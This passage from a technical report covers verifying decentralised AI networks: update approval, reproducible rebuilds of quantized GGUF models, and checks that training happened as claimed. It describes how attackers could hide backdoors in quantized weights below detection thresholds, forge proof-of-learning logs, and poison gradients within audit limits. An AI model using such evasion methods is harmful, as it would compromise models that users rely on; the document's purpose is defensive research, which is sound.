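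A network's client can check its own updates, so the network doesn't have to wait for PyPI's tools to change. The running version would record which repository, build process and build service to expect, and would refuse any update without a matching attestation. An attacker with a stolen upload token then couldn't reach existing users through the updater. New users have no earlier version to check the download, so they would still need to get those three details from somewhere other than the download page.

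Such a rule can also lock out honest developers. Before a project moves to another build service, its developers have to use the old service to publish an update that names the new one, or existing clients will reject the new releases. They can't do this if the old service has closed or expelled the project. The client therefore needs a second way to accept updates, which attackers will then target.

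A valid attestation identifies the build process that produced a package. It doesn't show that the package is safe, because somebody may have broken into that process, as happened in the first round of the Ultralytics attack.

### Who approves an update

Even if the build is perfect, somebody has to choose which source code becomes the next version of the client, and on a network with no centre it isn't obvious who should choose. Whoever does should approve the source revision and the program's digest together, so that nobody can attach the approval to a different build.

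The maintainers, the small group who can change the main repository, usually sign releases. They know the code and can act quickly. During the theft of July 2024, the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, noticed the unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Within another 15 minutes it had put the network's validators behind a firewall and stopped all transactions. The operators of a bridge to another blockchain had shut it ten minutes before that. By then the attacker had moved 3,000 TAO across, and a further 10,000 got stuck. But an organisation that can halt the whole network in 35 minutes has central control over it, even if the network is described as decentralised. A thief who takes over a maintainer's account, or a court that gives the maintainers an order, can use the same power. Requiring two or more maintainers to sign each release makes that power harder to steal but leaves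 it with the same group.

Token holders could vote instead, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens behind it. This moves the final decision from the developers to the largest holders, who may be few. Most voters can't judge the code and will follow somebody's recommendation. Voting is also slow, which is a serious problem when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Publishing the fix for a vote also shows everyone where the flaw is. Someone who steals keys can vote with them too. The 2024 attack drained several large validators, and a similar attacker could have used the stolen tokens to approve a malicious client before selling them.

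With several independently written clients, no single group's update reaches everybody. A backdoor in one client affects only the people who run it, and a disagreement between clients can reveal a fault. The protection is weaker than it appears if most participants choose the same client, or if all the clients use the same library for their keys. The bad release of bittensor-wallet would have affected any client that installed it. Writing a second client also costs a lot of money. In training networks, two correct programs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different weights, so the network would need a rule for how much difference to allow, and an attacker could hide small changes within that limit.

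The last option is a threshold of rebuilders. The network lists n independent parties, each of which builds the proposed version from source and signs the digest it gets. Clients install the update only when at least k of the signatures name the same digest. To approve a program that doesn't match the source, an attacker has to corrupt k rebuilders, while blocking an honest update takes only

n − k + 1

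of them. With seven rebuilders and a threshold of five, an attacker needs five to pass a false build and three to stop a good one. Raising the threshold makes the first attack harder and the second easier.

Rebuilders protect only the step from source to program, so they would all sign a backdoor that a maintainer had put in the source. They also need to be different people, which brings back the Sybil problem, and whoever keeps the list of rebuilders gains some control over updates. Large validators are natural candidates because they have money at stake, but they should rebuild on separate machines, since a backdoored client may already control their validating machines. Finding enough volunteers could also be hard, because few people rebuild Debian. Some of the tools are being developed. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports on Lila, a system by Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen for decentralised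 monitoring of reproducibility in NixOS, another version of Linux.

These options work better together than alone. The maintainers could propose a version, and the client could wait for a threshold of rebuilders to confirm it and then for a fixed delay, say three days, before installing it. bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 was available for less than three days, so this delay would have kept clients from installing it. The delay would not have stopped Bittensor 6.12.2 unless somebody had used the time to inspect the package, because nobody raised the alarm for six weeks. A delay also leaves every participant exposed for three more days when the update fixes a vulnerability that attackers already know about. The network could let a larger number of rebuilders, perhaps six of the seven, waive the delay in an emergency, but an attacker with a malicious change in the source would then try to disguise it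 as an urgent fix.

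## Checking that a converted model comes from the registered weights

Rebuilders can check model files as well as programs. Many people run a quantized copy of a model, usually in the GGUF format. The copy's digest doesn't match the registered one even if the conversion was honest, so a rebuilder has to repeat the conversion and compare the result with the published file.

People often convert and re-upload models they didn't develop. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures use of open models, found that these re-uploads are especially prevalent for small, popular models. Some developers convert their own models, including IBM, whose *gguf* project automates the process for its Granite models. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models, 61 had copies from at least two independent publishers.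 The paper also compared different publishers' copies of the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of 738 such groups the publishers had no identical file in common. Two copies with different digests may therefore both be genuine conversions of the same weights.

### What a signature on the copy leaves open

Suppose a network registers a model, and a volunteer called Carol publishes a 4-bit copy and signs it. Her signature identifies her key, but it would be just as valid if she had altered a few thousand weights to plant a backdoor. The developer's signature can't rule this out either, because it covers only the original files.

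Liu and Tsai describe the conversion as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights, usually stored at 16 bits each
- θ, the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor
- C, an optional calibration file, or "imatrix", which the converter makes by running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most
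- M, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- E, the environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor

Anyone who has all five can recompute Q and compare digests, provided that the same inputs always give the same bytes.

The usual quantizing program is part of llama.cpp, an open-source project for running models on ordinary computers. Its common "k-quant" formats divide the weights into superblocks of 256, and each superblock into smaller blocks. A block stores a small whole number, the code, for each weight, along with a scale that all its weights share. Leaving out an offset that some formats add,

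weight ≈ scale × code

With a scale of 0.02, the program stores a weight of 0.125 as the code 6, which decodes to 0.12. It searches for the scale that minimizes the total error in the block. If it has a calibration file, it counts errors in important weights more heavily.

### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. From each they chose one file, preferably in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header, which took 8 to 16 megabytes instead of several gigabytes. They then checked whether an outsider could get the source weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and the environment.

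None of the 198 passed. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision GGUF file. The environment was missing for all 198. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting that turned out to matter.

GGUF has no field for these details, so no file could have passed based on its metadata alone, and the result reflects the format as much as the publishers' habits. A rebuilder can still guess the environment and accept the file if the digests match. Liu and Tsai later showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files, but they didn't measure how often it would work across the whole sample.

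### Why honest computers get different bytes

The environment matters because the processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. If a result lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring numbers, the processor rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

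Suppose a program has to add 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴. If it starts with the 1, the first sum is exactly halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, and it rounds down to 1. The same thing happens with the second addition:

round(round(1 + 2⁻²⁴) + 2⁻²⁴) = round(1 + 2⁻²⁴) = 1

If the program adds the two small numbers first, it loses nothing:

round(1 + round(2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴)) = round(1 + 2⁻²³) = 1 + 2⁻²³

Both answers follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard fixes the result of each operation but not the order in which a program performs operations, as NVIDIA explains in its floating-point guide.

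Another difference comes from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Without it, the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. NVIDIA's guide gives an example with a = b = 1 + 2⁻²³ and c = −(1 + 2⁻²²). The exact product is

a × b = 1 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻⁴⁶

The last term is too small to fit beside the 1, so a separate multiplication rounds it away, and adding c gives 0. The fused instruction adds c to the full product before rounding and gives 2⁻⁴⁶.

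The programmer usually leaves this choice to the compiler. Clang, a widely used compiler, fuses operations by default, according to LLVM's *[Clang][doc] -ffp-contract options and standard compliance* (2025). The processor also has to support the instruction. The 64-bit Arm chips in Apple's current computers do, but a program compiled to run on any 64-bit x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make, can't rely on it. The same source code can therefore round differently on a Mac and an ordinary PC.

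In most calculations the difference is too small to notice, but the search for the best scale can magnify it. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the program picks, and a different scale can change the codes of the weights in that block.

Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing one 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats on an Apple M4 and on an x86 computer running Linux. On the same machine, ten runs always gave the same bytes. Between the machines, only one of the four formats matched, the 8-bit Q8_0, which doesn't use the k-quant scale search. When they turned fusing off with the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off`, all four matched.

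Turning fusing off hardly affected quality. The 4-bit model's perplexity was 10.750 with fusing off and 10.744 with it on, a difference small enough to be chance. The developer of the packaging tool ggufpacker had already traced the problem to fusing and, in July 2026, proposed making the no-fusing setting standard in llama.cpp. The project had not adopted the change as of September.

These differences are in the weights themselves, unlike the embedded dates that keep software builds from matching, so rebuilders have to control the arithmetic or record how the original converter did it.

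### Rebuilding eight files

For a full trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories by bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository included the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release number. They tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each, and compared the digests of the tensors. Whole-file digests would have differed even if the tensors matched, because the quantizer writes the calibration file's path on the converter's disk into the metadata.

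One of the eight files matched when rebuilt using only the information on the model card. Part of the problem was that the label "Q4_K_M" does not fix the precision of every tensor. In the three Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and given others 5, 6 or 8 bits, so the standard recipe produced a different file. The published file's header lists each tensor's precision, so a rebuilder can copy the recipe. The table gives the number of tensors that matched.

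| File | Card only, x86 | Recipe added, x86 | Recipe added and fusing off, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All 335 | All 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All 441 | All 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All 335 | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All 335 | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All 441 | All 441 |
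| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All 339 | Standard recipe already correct | All 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | Standard recipe already correct | 141 of 339 |

On x86, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit. Fusing was already off there by default for the newer releases, so only the recipe was missing. On Arm, five matched once fusing was off. Two of the other three differed in a single tensor, where all-zero blocks had different codes for the same values. A strict comparison of digests would still reject those two files.

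The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B failed the check on both machines. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the quantizing code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and fusing, and none reproduced the file. An older Qwen2.5-1.5B file failed in the same way. Four honest rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file.

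The method worked for newer files beyond these examples. Using the recipe on x86, Liu and Tsai exactly rebuilt all 23 of bartowski's published formats of the 0.8B model. They also rebuilt both files they tried from a Granite model, which has a different design. But all these files came from one publisher, and the study covers only llama.cpp's quantizer on CPUs. Popular methods that quantize on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results.

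### The calibration file

In the trial, Liu and Tsai used the calibration files that bartowski had published. They also tried to reproduce the file for the 0.8B model from the same weights, the same llama.cpp release and an identical copy of the sample text. Their file had the same structure as the published one and the same token counts in all 186 entries, but none of the entries had exactly the same importance values. The values typically differed by about one part in 18,000.

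When the testers quantized the model again with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. Turning fusing off didn't help, and the Arm and x86 computers also produced different results. The publisher may have used a GPU or another setup that adds up the values in a different order.

A rebuilder therefore needs the original calibration file, and the publisher has to record its digest. Nobody can yet check that the file came from the stated text. A dishonest converter could supply a specially chosen file, and the rebuild would still reproduce the resulting model exactly.

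### How much tampering the differences could hide

If an exact match is impossible, a rebuilder might accept a file that is almost the same. Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide in the differences the rebuilder allows.

Untampered 4-bit copies of the 1.5B model made with and without fusing differed in about 0.22 percent of their weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. An attacker who raises or lowers a weight's code by one typically changes the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about twenty times as much. A rebuilder can therefore count the weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

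If the rebuilder knows which two environments to compare, this test detects randomly placed changes to as little as 0.02 percent of a tensor's weights. Other pairs of environments differ more, and a rebuilder who doesn't know how the file was made has to allow for all of them, so the test reliably detects tampering only when it affects at least about 0.2 percent of the weights. In the 1.5B model, about two million weights could therefore be altered without being reliably detected.

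An attacker can also choose weights whose values barely change when their codes change. About 4.7 million weights in this model would escape the test this way, although such small changes affect the model's behaviour less when spread over the whole file.

Small changes to the right weights can still alter a model's output. The 1.5B model has a table with one row of numbers for each token, used both to process input tokens and to predict the next one. Liu and Tsai altered a single row to make its token more likely, keeping every change below the 0.1 threshold. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical tests detected it. They therefore recommend accepting only exact matches, because even one altered weight changes the digest.

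### A manifest for conversions

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest of the inputs:

| Entry in the manifest | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision weights | To start from the same source |
| Precision of every tensor | The format's name does not determine it |
| Digest of the calibration file | A recomputed file gives different weights |
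| Quantizer release, compiler settings and processor type | They affect rounding |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The quantizer does not compute them from the weights |

The manifest should also include the digest of the finished file, so that nobody can attach the manifest to a different file. Liu and Tsai reviewed standards for signing models and recording their history. These standards don't require the calibration file or enough detail about the environment. SLSA's provenance format has general fields that could hold both, so developers could add this information without a new format.

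Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users' software would look up those results instead of downloading the full-precision model. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy if the conversion is repeatable. A dishonest rebuilder could report a false mismatch, but anyone else can settle the dispute by repeating the conversion. The work needs no GPU, and Liu and Tsai did theirs on one Mac and one workstation.

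On an open network, rebuilders also have to check that the source weights in the manifest come from the registered model. Those weights are usually a 16-bit GGUF file that the converter made, while the network may have registered the model in safetensors format, which gives a different digest. Rebuilders therefore have to repeat that first conversion too, starting from the registered files. Liu and Tsai did this for one Qwen model, the only one they tested, and reproduced the published 16-bit file bit for bit.

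The chat template needs its own check. In the study, Liu and Tsai took the metadata from the published GGUF file and compared only the tensors. A rebuilder who did the same would approve a file with the right weights and a malicious template. The rebuilder should take the template from the registered model and compare it with the one in the converted file. If the converter changed the template for a good reason, somebody has to read the new version.

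When nobody can repeat a conversion exactly, the converter could run the quantizer inside a TEE, though this has the same weaknesses already described for builds. If only a few environments are plausible, rebuilders can also try each one and accept any exact match.

### Checking only a sample

A rebuilder could try to save work by recomputing a random sample of superblocks. Suppose the file has N superblocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the rebuilder checks k. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k superblocks from N. Of these selections, C(N − m, k) miss every altered superblock. All selections are equally likely, so the probability of finding at least one altered superblock is

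P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

When m is small, there is a simple approximation. Each altered superblock stays out of the sample with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that all m stay out is about (1 − k/N)ᵐ. With 10 altered superblocks in a million, 95 percent detection requires

(1 − k/1,000,000)¹⁰ = 0.05

The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so k is about 259,000. The rebuilder has to recompute more than a quarter of the file. With the same million superblocks and the same chance of detection, the number of checks depends heavily on how much the attacker changed:

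| Altered superblocks | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The method comes from research on cloud storage. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used it in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to let customers check that a storage company still had their files. If the company has damaged 1 percent of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 of them reveals the damage with over 99 percent probability. For smaller amounts of damage, Ateniese and colleagues add error-correcting data that the customer can use to repair the file. This doesn't work for conversions, because a dishonest converter would compute the error-correcting data from the altered model.

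Sampling is least useful against attacks that edit one row of the token table. In the 1.5B model, a row has 1,536 numbers, which fill six superblocks. A rebuilder would have to recompute about 39 percent of the file for a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the six.

The rebuilder also needs genuine source weights for every superblock in the sample. If the network registered one ordinary digest for the source file, the rebuilder has to download the whole file, 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, to check any part of it. A registered Merkle root would avoid this, but each superblock would then need its own proof. Since quantizing on a CPU takes little compute compared with training, recomputing the whole file is simpler.

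### An honest copy of a malicious model

Rebuilding a converted model can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the registered weights, just as rebuilding software can't reveal one that was already in the source code. An honest conversion may carry the backdoor into the quantized copy, and everyone who rebuilds that copy will get the same digest.

*Mind the Gap* demonstrated that attackers can prepare weights whose bad behaviour appears only after honest GGUF quantization, so the full-precision model may look harmless in tests. Validators who score only the registered weights would miss such an attack, so they should also test the quantized files that people will run.

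## Checking that a model was trained as claimed

Rebuilders can repeat a conversion on an ordinary workstation. Training is also a computation with declared inputs, so in principle a stranger could check it the same way:

final weights = Train(starting weights, data, code, seed; hardware)

The seed is the number the software uses to make its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. If a miner publishes all these inputs, anyone with enough hardware can rerun the training and compare digests.

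Rerunning the full training takes as much computation as the original run, and it may not produce the same weights because GPUs round differently. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so small differences grow. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained a small image model twice from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order. The final weights were 96 percent as far apart as those of two independently trained models. Software settings that limit randomness reduced this to 57 percent. When they repeated only one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1 percent, so a checker can repeat short stretches of training fairly closely.

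This favours networks that average updates, because each contribution is a short job that starts from shared weights. But the public inputs may not be enough to repeat the job. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns raw corrections into weight changes, usually keeps running averages from earlier steps, and a miner may also have carried over unsent parts of earlier updates. Without this private data, even an honest rerun gives a different update.

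### Checkpoint logs and how to forge them

In proof-of-learning, the trainer keeps a log, which serves as the proof. It contains the weights after every k steps (the checkpoints), the examples used in each step, digests of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier then does the following:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims that they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
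2. For each pass through the data, called an epoch, it sorts the logged changes by size and selects the Q largest.
3. For each selected change, it loads the earlier checkpoint, reruns k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The verifier accepts a change if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here W is the logged checkpoint, W′ the recomputed one, d a measure of distance and δ the tolerance for rounding differences.

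Jia and colleagues tested this on runs of 200 epochs with 390 steps each. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and five checks per epoch, the trainer would save 7,800 checkpoints, and the verifier would rerun about 13 percent of the training. The same number of checkpoints for a model the size of Covenant-72B would fill more than a petabyte.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log takes at least as much computation as training. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, showed how to forge one with far less computation. In their attack, a thief has somebody else's finished model and wants a log showing that the thief trained it. The thief picks random starting weights and places checkpoints along a straight line from them to the stolen weights, each much closer than δ to the next. The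 thief also records a learning rate, the setting that scales every weight change, of almost zero. When the verifier reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next, the weights barely move, so the result is within δ of the next checkpoint. The forgery passed even when the verifier checked every change. Making each false checkpoint took less computation than running the model once on a batch of examples.

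Another forgery exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest changes. In each epoch, the thief does five short bursts of real training at a high learning rate, so that they produce the largest changes, and invents the rest. In the tests, the verifier always selected the five real changes.

Choosing the intervals at random after the trainer has registered the checkpoint digests stops the thief from influencing the selection. A network that sets the learning rate itself would also reject a log with a rate near zero. But the verifier still needs a tolerance, and an attacker can hide other changes within it. Fang and colleagues conclude that building a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep learning optimises weights.

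Some blockchain designs have the same weaknesses. In *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, Navarro, Standing and colleagues describe a system in which submitters post snapshots of a model and verifiers retrain some of the intervals between them. An algorithm selects intervals in which the weights changed unusually, so a submitter who knows the algorithm could steer the selection. The system also treats any difference between a snapshot and the rerun as a breach of integrity, so it would wrongly flag honest submitters whose GPUs round differently.

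Krzywiecki and Wechta (2025), in *Proof of Training*, have several nodes repeat each stage of training and confirm the result on a blockchain. To stop a node from simply copying the published weights, they ask for a "training secret", computed from the model's error on each example in a batch:

ρ = H(l_b ‖ H(l_{b−1} ‖ … H(l₂ ‖ H(l₁)) …))

Here l₁ to l_b are the errors on the b examples. Training software normally averages these errors and discards them, so nobody can recover them from the weights. However, a training step produces the errors before it works out how to change the weights, which takes more computation. If a stage consists of one batch, a lazy node could compute the errors with about a third of the work and copy the rest. The scheme also requires training to give identical results on every device, because a rounding difference in a single error would change the whole secret.

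### Random audits with a gradient test

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful form of selective retraining. The trainer records digests of checkpoints on a blockchain before a random draw selects the intervals to audit. A committee reruns those intervals and compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the list of raw corrections that a training step calculates, one for each weight, before the optimizer scales them. Scaling can make a deviation in the weights look small, and a single overall distance can hide a large deviation in a few values. OVIG therefore compares the whole range of differences with limits measured in honest reruns on different GPUs.

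The tests included trainers who skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, secretly trained at lower precision or altered the input data. OVIG detected all of these in the intervals it checked. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the limits and adds as much of a harmful gradient as those limits allow, to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Without a check, this worked on 86 of 100 targets in the language model Qwen3-4B. With OVIG, it worked on none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. With the same spacing, a version of proof-of-learning's distance check let every attack through.

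Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed such an attack. In a separate test on an image model, the attack succeeded on all ten chosen targets, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

Long intervals between checkpoints make the method practical. For a modelled run of a million steps that trains one part of Qwen3-4B, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. Auditing 5 percent of the run with a committee of five adds 14.3 percent to the total computation.

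But that audit covers only 25 of the 500 intervals, so a trainer who cheats in one interval escapes detection 95 percent of the time. OVIG relies on a deposit to deter cheating, and Su and colleagues calculate that about $493 is enough for this job. A cheat would then lose about $25 on average. That may deter somebody who wants to save on computation, but an attacker who wants a backdoor in a widely used model might gladly accept that loss. In the image-model test, manipulating 100 of the 10,000 steps was enough for each target. To guard against sabotage, a network would need a much larger deposit or audit.

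The committee also needs an honest majority, and the limits may not hold for a different model or type of GPU. Su and colleagues leave out attacks on the optimizer's stored averages.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An auditor who repeats a whole training run and finds that the result is wrong still has to convince people who can't repeat it. A dispute protocol lets the auditor and trainer find the first step on which they disagree, so a referee with little computing power needs to check only that step.

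Suppose a run has 1,024 checkpoints after the starting weights, and the trainer has registered the Merkle root of all their digests. An auditor repeats the run and gets a different digest for checkpoint 1,024. Both sides agree on checkpoint 0, the start. They compare the checkpoint halfway between, then keep the half that begins with agreement and ends with disagreement. If the trainer first cheated just before checkpoint 700, the search goes like this:

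| Round | Checkpoint compared | Do the digests match? | The dispute is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 512 and 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 512 and 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 640 and 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 640 and 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 672 and 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 688 and 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 696 and 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 696 and 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 698 and 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 699 and 700 |

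The search takes ten rounds because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The referee then loads checkpoint 699, reruns the training to checkpoint 700 and sees whose digest is right. Each digest comes with a Merkle proof, so neither side can change its answers during the search, and the two sides exchange only about 7 kilobytes in total. A trainer who doesn't answer in time loses.

The referee does little work, but the auditor still has to repeat the entire training run. If the system works, trainers will be honest most of the time. Auditors have to be paid for those runs too, or they will skip audits to save money.

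### Making different GPUs agree

The search works only if honest runs of the same training produce identical digests. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trained the image model ResNet-50 on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and settings for repeatable operations. The accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent, so the final weights differed. With ordinary training, an auditor using a different type of GPU would have disputed an honest trainer's result.

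In their solution, the trainer and the auditor both calculate at 64-bit precision and round the result of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few digits, which the rounding removes. Occasionally, two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding wherever this could happen, and the auditor rounds the same way.

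The method gave exactly the same weights for every pairing of trainer and auditor across three GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed logs took up about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2, so 100 epochs of ResNet-50 would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged directions in each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

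A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose the logged directions to influence the result. With n such choices, the trainer could pick from 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because all of these models come from the prescribed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis for later.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the logs by controlling the order of the arithmetic. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company building a network for machine-learning computation. Their library, RepOps, replaces the usual GPU programs. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a long sum:

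C[i, j] = A[i, 1] · B[1, j] + A[i, 2] · B[2, j] + …

RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once but always adds the terms within one entry in the same order. This uses the GPU less efficiently. Training a billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on a T4, an older and smaller chip.

Verde gives the same job to at least two trainers and settles their disputes in two phases. The first phase finds the step where they diverged. The trainers send all their logged digests at once, then rerun the disputed stretch with more frequent checkpoints. In a run of 1,024 steps, they could send 32 digests and then another 32, finding the step in two rounds instead of the ten needed if they repeatedly halved the interval. The second phase compares digests of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. The referee then recomputes at most one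 operation, such as a matrix multiplication, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Saving more checkpoints takes more storage but reduces how much of the job the trainers must rerun in a dispute. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints per level take up a few hundred gigabytes, and the trainers rerun under 6 percent of the job. With 100 checkpoints, the storage rises to a few terabytes and the rerun falls to about 1 percent.

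One honest trainer is enough to get the right result accepted, but if all the trainers collude, they can get a false result accepted. On an open network, one person could own all the accounts assigned to a job. RepOps, as described in 2025, supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU per trainer, whereas each Covenant-72B miner used at least eight GPUs. Gensyn had not yet put the referee on a blockchain, partly because Ethereum's programs have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

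*TAO* (2025) still searches for one disputed operation but allows small differences in the results. The final check uses a mathematical limit on rounding error or, if that limit is too loose, a committee vote based on measured errors. Participants can therefore use normal GPU programs, but, as with proof-of-learning, an attacker can hide some changes within the allowed differences.

Exact agreement takes much less extra time when the hardware is identical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips took 1.6 to 8.2 percent longer. An open network could get this benefit by requiring everyone to use the same chip, but fewer people could then join.

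### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a file that lets a checker confirm that the trainer did a stated computation, without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The trainer publishes the proof along with a commitment to the weights, which works like a digest. The checker doesn't repeat any training, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The trainer does nearly all the computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the original program.

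Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved single training steps of a simplified, 10-million-parameter version of the image model VGG-11. Each step used 16 images and had a 1.36-megabyte proof, which took about 15 minutes to generate according to Arun and colleagues, or 22 according to Srivastava and colleagues. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard training set, would take about a month. With rounding logs, training and auditing the same step took 6 seconds.

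OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model for which anyone has proved that a training step was done as claimed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step of adapter training on OPT-13B. Adapter training leaves most of a model's weights fixed. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite only image models with tens of millions of parameters.

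*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the task easier by proving the result of training instead of the process. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the texts are chosen after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking them took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, which were measured separately.

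A proof of this kind is useful when the weights are secret. Open networks publish the weights, so validators can run the same test themselves. The proof would not show how the miner trained the model, either. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also concerns a finished model. Its system, FlashProve, is meant to prove that a response came from the model a provider committed to, which would help at the serving step.

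Existing proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, because their mathematics requires exact arithmetic. They therefore prove a close imitation of the training that a GPU did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for very large runs that would check the GPU's own arithmetic:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes H(H(architecture) ‖ Merkle root of the data ‖ Merkle root of the starting weights).
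2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes them in a chain of hashes.
3. Devices installed by the auditor record digests of the data passing between the trainer's machines, so that the trainer can't invent a run that never happened.
4. The auditor selects random steps. The trainer reruns them and proves that samples of the arithmetic match the published roots.

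They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. Other researchers had earlier estimated that the overhead of proving such a run would be about 500,000 times the cost of training.

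The design would suit a company with one data centre much better than an open network. It doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, and the auditor would have to install a device at every miner's site. A weaker version uses network cards that sign what they record, so it is another form of trusted hardware.

### Training inside trusted hardware

Some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, can train a model inside a TEE. The training program can add digests of the data, the starting weights and the result to the statement the hardware signs. The checker verifies the signature and compares the digests, without rerunning the training. Training inside a TEE is somewhat slower than training outside one, but it takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof.

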